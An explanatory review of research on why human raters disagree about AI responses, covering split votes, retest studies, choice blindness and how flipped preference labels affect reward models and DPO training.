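AI judges had the same difficulty as ordinary reward models. A judge using the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark named a winner in 74% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some assistants complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the ones that complied. In six others, an assistant asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred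 a different response in five of them. Such a benchmark could therefore penalize an assistant for checking what the user needs, even if many users would welcome the question.

### Predicting the whole vote

AI judges can also learn to predict the share of people who would prefer each response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers response B, and y is 1 if the sampled rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer B, a prediction of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while a prediction of 1 gets 0.70. The average reward is highest when the model reports the true share, even with only one vote per pair.

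This method could let a developer learn about disagreement without paying ten people to judge every pair. In one comparison, a model trained on single votes for 50,000 prompts had a mean squared error of 0.076 in its predicted vote shares, compared with 0.097 for the same model trained on ten votes for each of 5,000 prompts. The training methods also differed, so the wider range of prompts may not explain the whole gain. The votes came from personas played by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a distribution of simulated votes, but doesn't show that it can do the same for human votes.

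Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected unusually many human votes. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, 25 people rated each of 15 responses and another 25 compared each of ten pairs of responses. On some pairs, votes were split almost evenly among all the options. Scores from reward models and AI judges tracked the average human rating less closely where raters disagreed most.

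Part of that drop may be statistical. Responses that divide raters tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and correlations fall when there is less variation to predict. And even 25 votes give only a rough estimate of opinion. If 15 of 25 people prefer a response, its support in the wider population could be between about 40% and 80%.

### When raters may accept several answers

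Forced choice can make people appear to disagree when they would be content with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided forced choice in a study of 20 Malaysians. They based their prompts on topics from Malaysian forums and podcasts, mostly ones where religion, language or region might affect the answer. For each of 107 prompts, three participants read three AI responses and marked each as acceptable or not, with a short justification.

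On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner would discard answers that most people accept. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A rater from Sabah might reasonably prefer the later date.

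The 79% is close to what chance would produce, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. By a stricter count, more than one response was accepted by all three participants on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The written justifications suggest that people had reasons for their ratings, but the totals are no evidence that they shared those reasons.

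The study does show that results depend heavily on what raters are asked. People accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, which a forced choice would have hidden. But people can accept two responses and still clearly prefer one, so the result doesn't show that reward models should score both equally.

### Differences between groups and within them

If needs and tastes explain much of the disagreement, people with different backgrounds might prefer different responses. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to differ.

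The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Some of these shifts may be noise, since random samples of only 100 participants produced no clear leader among the top ten models.

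In the American sample, participants chose even the most popular model first only 45% of the time when it was among the four on screen. Random choice would give 25%, so their preferences were partly shared but still often differed. Participants also disagreed more about the importance of an AI reflecting their values than about the importance of basic quality. When asked how important it was for an AI to be factual, fluent or helpful, they gave average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. For reflecting their own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

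PRISM is limited as evidence about split votes because participants wrote their own prompts and received their own sets of responses. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among people who wrote near-identical prompts, including a group of 14 who asked whether God exists, but these people were not all choosing between the same responses.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, such as a request for travel advice or a wedding toast, participants chose among the same four responses. For most prompts, one response leaned towards traditional values and another towards secular ones, or one stressed security and another self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

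The researchers found large differences within each country but little difference between countries on these two dimensions, so nationality was a poor guide to which response someone would choose. This is compatible with the taste view, since neighbours can have different tastes, but it counts against the idea that a developer could handle most disagreement by making one version of an assistant per country.

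Some of the variation within countries could also be due to chance. Each participant saw 20 prompts, and about 14 of them concerned the two dimensions, so a person's score on each dimension averaged only about seven choices. If people had chosen at random among the balanced response and the two extremes, their scores would have centred on "balanced" with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual scores also centred on "balanced", so their spread overstates how much people's lasting preferences differ.

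The same study suggests that ordinary datasets can hide differences in taste. The researchers gave the survey prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all the English responses leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 15% of sets of four responses from one model included a traditional one. A rater who wanted a traditional response would usually have had none to choose, so the vote would not have recorded that preference. Asking a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values raised the share to 60%.

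Meta used this method for its Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people and includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. In most other datasets, the responses are probably more alike in the values they express. That may be one reason why disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were so often about length and format.

### Tuning a model to one person

A direct test of the taste view is to tune a model to a person's ratings and ask that person to try it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, nearly two years after those participants gave their ratings. Each person talked to four anonymous models side by side. The first was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's ratings. The third had similar training but also learned a short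 numerical code for each participant. The fourth had only a written description of the participant in its instructions.

After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the model tuned on pooled ratings 28.5%, the unmodified model 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%. The difference between the two tuned models was borderline statistically significant. After a full conversation, how often people ranked each of these two first did not differ significantly.

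The results were similar for ratings out of 100. Tuning on pooled ratings added 4.3 points to the unmodified model's score, and individual tuning added another 1.5. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from preferences that participants shared. Participants tended to like longer and more specific responses, for example.

If stable personal tastes caused most disagreement, one might expect individual tuning to help more. But this test would have had difficulty detecting such tastes. The median PRISM participant had provided only 19 comparisons, which is little data for learning a person's preferences. The original models also had instructions to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, so participants had little chance to express a taste for long or short answers, the most common source of divided votes in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied.

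Participants' general wishes did seem to last. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people can easily agree with their own earlier statements, especially broad ones about honesty or politeness, and someone can hold such a principle for years while choosing differently between two similar responses on different days.

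The individual votes in MultiPref could help show whether raters disagree because their tastes differ, since each rater judged around 200 pairs. A rater who prefers brevity should repeatedly choose the shorter response across different prompts. But each rater voted only once on a particular pair. Someone who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces may have wanted a short answer, or may have had no firm view and picked one to move on. Only a second rating of the same pair by that person could help distinguish these explanations.

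## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

On the sceptical view of disagreement, many raters have no settled preference between the two responses they compare. Some have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever catches their attention, and might form a different one next week. Two such raters can disagree without either making a mistake and without any lasting difference in taste. If this view is right, people will often disagree with themselves too, so the main way to test it is to ask the same person about the same responses twice.

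### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea began in research on political opinion. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers correlated only weakly from one survey to the next, and Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

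Part of his evidence was that the correlations were almost as low over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlations should have been lower over the longer period. A correlation of 0.4 over each two-year gap, for example, would fall to about 0.16 over four years. Random answers fit the pattern better because they do not become more random with time. Stable opinions that a survey measures badly also fit it better, because the measurement error is the same after two years as after four. Retests of AI ratings are ambiguous in the same way.

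Psychologists reached a related conclusion by studying how people choose between gambles. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one.

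Slovic argues that people give more weight to features that match the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so a large prize has more influence on a price than on a choice. In a later experiment, the share of these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the question affects that preference. Constructed preferences differ from non-attitudes because they vary with the question in a partly predictable way.

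Several economists tried to eliminate the reversals with higher stakes and better controls, and mostly failed. The reversals disappeared only in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Raters of AI responses rarely face such a penalty, since few projects ask them the same question twice.

Judgments of AI responses also often differ between formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scores and rankings of the same responses gave contradictory preferences in about 60% of the feedback. That figure includes many cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner. People called the responses equal in 31% of rankings and 41% of scores. When a ranking had a winner, the scores agreed with it more than half the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students were similarly inconsistent between formats.

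### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these ideas to RLHF. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with ambiguous requests and questions of value, and they sort ratings into four types:

| Type | What the rater does | Sign | Example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Very different scores for the same item, with no plausible reason to like or dislike it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
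| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Large differences between scores for equivalent items that people could reasonably judge in several ways | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the response or misunderstands the task | Scores that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | A response that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
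| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, which may still be forming | Similar scores over time and across wordings, or moderate differences if the attitude is still forming | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The four types need different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and would ask better questions where raters construct their preferences. Artifacts require clearer tasks or better screening of raters. Only genuine preferences justify methods that represent different tastes, such as tuning a model to one person.

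The types are hard to tell apart in practice because non-attitudes and constructed preferences both produce different scores for the same item. The researcher has to decide whether the item gives people anything to have a preference about. Consistent scores can also mislead. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass a retest even though they are measuring different things.

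### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale.

This is weaker evidence of instability than it appears, because the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the rest, the person may have liked one response better. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. That count may include different responses to a single prompt, which people would be expected to score differently, but the paper does not explain the difference between the two rates.

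For a stricter test, the team kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine preference that was still forming.

The 57% is a share of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. The team chose these 44 pairs because their scores differed, and they do not say how many exact repeats received similar scores. If all 683 pairs had been exact repeats, the 25 non-attitudes would have made up just under 4% of them. So even if every classification is correct, the share among exact repeats could be anywhere from just under 4% to 57%.

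The classifications are also open to question. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and the other seven concerned factual questions. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so any large change in its score was a non-attitude. But PRISM participants rated up to four opening responses together, so a person with a consistent preference might give the same greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside a friendlier one. Even if the classifications are right, scores for replies to "Hello" are a poor guide to how people judge two explanations of photosynthesis.

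The same paper reports more dramatic results from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words. For three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results concern harm, not helpfulness. The consistency measure behind the 18.6% also compared a person's scores for different prompts on the same theme, rather than retesting them on the same prompt.

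### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tests response preferences more directly, in a study of whether people like assistants to use saved information about them. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, a language model wrote one response with access to the participant's saved information and one without it. Participants then said which response they would prefer to receive and whether it was slightly or much better.

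Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers:

| First verdict | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

These figures are low for people judging answers to their own questions. The pairs should also have been fairly easy to judge, because the researchers had used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially. Three days later, raters changed more than a quarter of their "much better" verdicts. The researchers then used only "much better" verdicts to train and test their reward model.

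Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes were not reversals. Moving from a slight preference to a tie is a small change, but the published figures do not separate ties from reversals. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for only ten people making all the judgments. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

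Even a precise retest figure of 68% would not show how many choices lacked a preference, because the same figure can arise whether people have a preference on every pair or on only about a third of them. Leaving ties aside, suppose each person leans towards one response in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. They will choose the same response twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If people instead have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, they will repeat their choice on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 68%.

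The 68% rate of self-agreement matters for the view that needs and tastes differ. If raters disagree because each has different lasting tastes, people should agree with themselves much more often than with each other. Yet 68% is within the range of 63% to 81% that studies of AI responses usually find between two different people. The comparison is only suggestive, because those studies used other responses and rating formats. The memory study has no figure for agreement between participants, because each judged a different set of responses.

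There appears to be no larger published retest of helpfulness preferences. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) write in *Rating Roulette* that data on raters' agreement with themselves are "completely missing" from the human ratings in existing benchmarks. They tested the self-agreement of AI judges instead. Their most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench comparisons, so a developer cannot assume that an AI judge will be more consistent than a person.

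### Evidence of more consistent raters

Some small retests on related tasks found steadier raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were. Each person saw three pairs again later in the session, with the left and right responses swapped. Across the 24 repeats, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 19 for similarity of meaning and 18 for similarity of form. No score changed by more than one point.

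Different people agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning, and two people's scores differed by more than one point in about a fifth of comparisons. Raters would be expected to agree with themselves but not with each other if they applied different but stable standards. However, these raters were judging similarity, not helpfulness, and some may have remembered their earlier answers, since repeats came as few as 13 items after the originals.

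Raters were also fairly stable in a study of personal taste. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, partly according to whether they found them annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one person kept the same label 61 times (76%) and the other 67 times (84%). Few of the changes involved the "annoying" label, partly because the raters seldom used it.

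Two other studies have some relevance to stability but don't test it directly. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared pairs of written replies to a claim. Between 83% and 89% of each person's choices fitted a ranking derived from those same choices. These high percentages may not show consistent preferences, because each reply appeared in fewer than three of a person's comparisons on average. With so few comparisons, a ranking can fit many of the choices even if some of them were random.

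The other study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), asked people whether one sentence follows from another and let them choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose a single label 83% of the time, so much of the disagreement was between people who each gave a clear answer. This counts against the idea that most disagreement comes from people who know they are undecided. It does not rule out constructed preferences, because someone can give a clear answer today and a different one tomorrow.

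### Secretly swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After some choices, a new page showed the response the participant had selected and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their choice.

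Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One person had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it for "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this effect choice blindness and had found it earlier in experiments where people chose between photographs of faces.

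Participants who missed a swap may still have had a real preference. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen, and the page showed them only one. A person could have good reasons for choosing a response, forget its exact wording and still choose it again if both were on the screen. Some participants may also have suspected a mistake but kept quiet. Nine people described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected during the task.

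The written justifications give a better idea of what people remembered:

| Content of the justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said the response was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 cases, people justified their choice with features of the response they had really chosen, although a different one was on the screen, which would be unlikely if they had chosen without reading or caring. Only 42 justifications clearly adopted the swapped response, but these show that people can give plausible reasons for a response they rejected a moment earlier. Developers who ask raters to explain their choices, as the HelpSteer2-Preference team did, should therefore not treat a sensible explanation as proof of a settled preference.

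In the same experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, where coin tosses would be expected to give 50%. This result is less striking, but it may be better evidence of how firm the choices were. The low agreement could also have other causes, such as errors in the original labels or different ideas of what makes a response better. Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, lists retesting people's preferences as future work.

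### Inattention and weak preferences

Inattention could explain many of the inconsistent ratings, even if raters have settled preferences. Someone who skims a response one day and reads it carefully the next may give it two different scores. If so, better screening or shorter sessions would solve much of the problem, as the rater-error view suggests.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and gave consistent answers on clear cases. They also found that demographic, psychological and other recorded traits predicted very little of it, so it does not seem confined to an identifiable group of bad raters. But careful people have lapses too, and an attention check covers only a few moments of a session. The researchers' method also cannot separate a lapse from a non-attitude. A distracted person's low score for a friendly greeting counts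 as a non-attitude, while the same person's high score for a response that merely repeats the question counts as an artifact.

Another reply is that an inconsistent preference can still be real. Economists and psychologists use random-utility models, in which an option's value to a person varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average. Someone who would choose Response A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley-Terry formula represents as a reward gap of about 1.1. That person would make the same choice twice in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of retests. The memory study found a similar figure, 59%, for slight preferences, so those choices may have contained useful information even though many of them changed.

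The same model can also represent a non-attitude as a reward gap of zero. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that random utility is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences, but they object that the model provides no way to distinguish a weak preference from a choice that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the question.

This objection is strongest when undecided raters all rely on the same cue. If they choose at random, their votes split evenly. If they tend to pick the response on the left, a developer can cancel the effect by randomising the order. But if they pick the longer response because it looks more thorough, their votes will consistently favour length, and a reward model trained on those votes will score longer responses higher, as if raters preferred them.

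## The view that training averages out rating noise

A reward model trains on tens of thousands of response pairs, and many of them show the same pattern, such as a response that follows the instructions being rated above one that ignores them, so no single label determines what the model learns. On the averaging view, developers can tolerate a lot of rating error, whatever its cause, as long as the errors do not all favor the same kind of response.

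If raters pick the wrong response 16% of the time, then in 1,000 pairs where only one response follows the instructions, about 840 labels will favour following instructions and 160 will favour ignoring them, give or take a dozen. Even ten such pairs would usually be enough, because wrong labels would equal or outnumber correct ones only about 1% of the time. With a 40% error rate, that would happen in 37% of sets of ten pairs, though 1,000 pairs would still be plenty. Averaging therefore works well for lessons that recur often and poorly for rare ones, such as a fine point of chemistry that comes up in a handful of pairs.

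Supporters of this view would buy one cheap label per pair and spend the savings on more pairs. The best evidence from real raters comes from Meta's experiment with AI characters, where reward models trained on one random vote per pair were about as accurate as those trained only on unanimous pairs.

Averaging out the noise also requires that the model not memorise individual labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *When Human Preferences Flip* that neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later. This is one reason to stop training after a single pass through the data.

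### What random flips do to a preference

Let p be the probability that an error-free label favours response A, and let e be the flip rate. A recorded label favours A if the rater preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and a flip did occur:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 90% of ratings would favor one response without noise, and a random 16% of ratings are flipped, about 77% of the recorded ratings will favor it. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 27, because a flip rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e. The preferred response stays the same as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

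The reward gap that fits these labels falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to 1.2. Wide gaps shrink more than narrow ones. At the same flip rate, the gap for a preference of 0.6 falls from 0.41 to 0.27, while the gap for a preference of 0.99 falls from 4.6 to 1.6. No gap can exceed 1.66, because 16% of the labels are flipped even when everyone prefers the same response. Random flips therefore obscure how much better a response is more than they obscure which one is better.

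A smaller gap is not always a problem. In the standard theory of RLHF, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer could compensate by halving β. This change would not correct the uneven shrinkage or remove the added uncertainty from noisier data.

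Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, estimated the cost of that uncertainty. For a simplified class of models, they proved a performance guarantee for a noise-corrected version of DPO. To get the same guarantee as with clean labels, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs:

| Flip rate | Share of the lead that remains | Noisy pairs needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
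|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 15,600 |
| 16% | 68% | 21,600 |
| 20% | 60% | 27,800 |
| 30% | 40% | 62,500 |
| 40% | 20% | 250,000 |
| 45% | 10% | 1,000,000 |

When all pairs are equally hard, (1 − 2e)² is also the raters' kappa, so the multiplier is 1 divided by kappa. As noise increases, the number of pairs needed rises modestly at first and then steeply. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles that number, while raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples it.

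### More raters or more pairs

A developer can also reduce error by asking several people about each pair. If three raters each make independent errors 16% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

3 × 0.16² × 0.84 + 0.16³ = 0.069

Majority voting therefore cuts the error rate from 16% to about 7%. With five raters it falls to about 3%.

But three votes cost three times as much as one. With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. By the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, the single labels are worth about 13,900 clean pairs and the majority votes about 7,400. Single labels are the better use of the budget at any flip rate, because a majority of three is never worth more than 2.25 single labels.

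This comparison assumes that new pairs are free. Responses cost little to generate, but a developer may have only a few hundred good prompts in a specialised field. Extra votes may then be the only way to get more information. They are also useful in a test set, where each label counts towards the score.

The advantage of single labels may also be small. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites OpenAI's estimate that doubling its summary data raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1%. Among the four datasets tested in the paper, the largest average gain was 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. Going from 7,400 to 13,900 clean pairs is slightly less than one doubling. Extra pairs help most when they resemble the tasks the developer cares about. On RewardBench, which covers tasks unlike some of the training data, more pairs often brought no improvement and sometimes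 lowered the score.

The drop from 16% to 7% also depends on all pairs being equally hard. If raters are certain about some pairs and guess at random on the rest, the majority of three guesses is still random, so voting removes no error. Those errors may do little harm, however, if the raters were guessing because the two responses were equally good.

### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with human labels that they kept out of training. Errors in those labels limit the score. If two raters agree 73% of the time and all pairs of responses are equally hard, each rater is wrong on about 16% of pairs, so a perfect reward model would match a single rater's label about 84% of the time. If the raters are instead always right on some pairs and guess on the others, a perfect model would match 73% of the time.

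A reward model can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. At 16% label error, a model that picks the better response 80% of the time will match about 70% of the labels. If it improves to 90%, it will match only 77%. Noisy test labels understate improvement, which helps explain why Meta's reward models seemed to barely improve when the team tested them on single votes.

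### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Researchers can test the averaging view by reversing some labels on purpose and training on the result. Shen and colleagues did this with four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels reversed:

| Starting model | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | UltraFeedback | LMSYS Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
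|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise, but reporting the percentage of accuracy retained makes the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that fell from 70% to 63% would keep 90% of its accuracy but lose 7 of its 20 points above chance. If it kept only 78.9%, the worst figure in the table, it would fall to about 55% and lose about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

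The models also became less confident as Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, with the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moving towards 0.5. The flip formula predicts this, since with 30% of labels reversed, even a unanimous preference appears as 70 to 30. On UltraFeedback, the less confident models were better calibrated. The average mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

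Wu, whose swapped-choice experiment showed that raters rarely notice a reversal, also measured how reversed labels affect a reward model. He used all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's data and randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

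Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and it reached chance only at 50%. Wu warns that a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the damage. But the flip formula predicts this pattern, since random flips shrink gaps without changing which response scores higher. A halved gap does not by itself mean the model has learned less.

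Other measurements in the same experiment show the damage more clearly than accuracy does. With only 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa disagreed with the model trained on the original labels about which response was better on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely fell because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs. The models also relied more on length, with the correlation between reward and length rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Labels contain no information at that level of noise, so this tendency must come from the model or the training procedure.

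### Effects on the assistant's responses

Developers use reward models to choose or reinforce responses. Wu tested the first use with best-of-N selection, where a language model generates N responses and the reward model selects one. For each of 200 prompts, he generated up to 64 responses, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. He then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels.

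As Wu reversed more labels, selection brought less benefit. The original model's picks scored 0.335 higher than random choices, while the picks of the model trained on 50% reversed labels scored no higher than random. This comparison favours the original model because it graded its own picks. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. The maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher even if the scores are meaningless, so a rising reward is not evidence of better responses.

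Gao and colleagues tested how noise affects models fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts and to reply to helpfulness prompts. They treated the preferences of a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of responses, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers added errors to the labels at rates from 5% to 50%. They then tuned the language model on these labels with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred its response to the untuned model's.

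Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but it did harm once the labels were completely random. The flip formula explains why added noise does more damage at higher noise levels. Going from no noise to 10% removes a fifth of the preferred response's lead in the labels, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of the lead that remains.

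The usual agreement rates of 63% to 81% imply that each rater is wrong on about 11% to 25% of pairs, if errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard. Performance falls more slowly in that range, which supports the averaging view. If raters are instead certain about some pairs and guess on the rest, 63% agreement implies an error rate of 37%, close to where performance begins to fall quickly.

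### Which labels are wrong

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labeling error and found that all three did about equal harm at the same overall error rate. In the first, every label had the same chance of being reversed. In the second, reversals were more likely when the gold model scored the two responses similarly, as one would expect of human raters. In the third, random amounts added to each response's score sometimes changed which one won.

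Wu found that the effect of labeling errors depended heavily on which pairs were mislabeled. He reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward gaps or those with the largest. Reversing the small-gap pairs removed nearly all of what the reward models learned, while reversing the large-gap pairs removed little of it. DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of test pairs with the small-gap labels reversed, 23% with the large-gap labels reversed, and 20% with 30% of labels reversed at random.

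These results are compatible because the two experiments distributed their errors differently. In all three of Gao and colleagues' conditions, each label was more likely to be right than wrong, even for near-ties, so averaging over similar pairs would still favour the right answer. Wu reversed every label in the group he chose, so similar pairs all had wrong labels. Averaging works if every pair has a 30% chance of a wrong label, but if 30% of pairs are always labelled wrongly, it reinforces the mistake when the model can recognise that kind of pair.

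This does not explain why reversing close pairs did more damage than reversing clear ones, since Wu reversed every label in both groups. He suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The Bradley-Terry penalty does push harder on pairs the model has not yet separated, with a push of 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.12 at a correct gap of 2. But reversing the label on a clear pair with that gap would produce a push of 0.88 in the wrong direction, so one might have expected reversing clear pairs to do more damage.

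In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, another study of Anthropic's data, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models and sorted the pairs by the average score gap in favour of the labelled winner. They then trained new models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on data from the lowest fifth, where the ten models disagreed with the label, did worse than chance. Those trained on data from the next fifth, where the gap was near zero, did about as well as chance. If models learn so little from close pairs, reversing those labels should do little harm, which makes Wu's result more puzzling. It needs to be replicated before developers rely on it.

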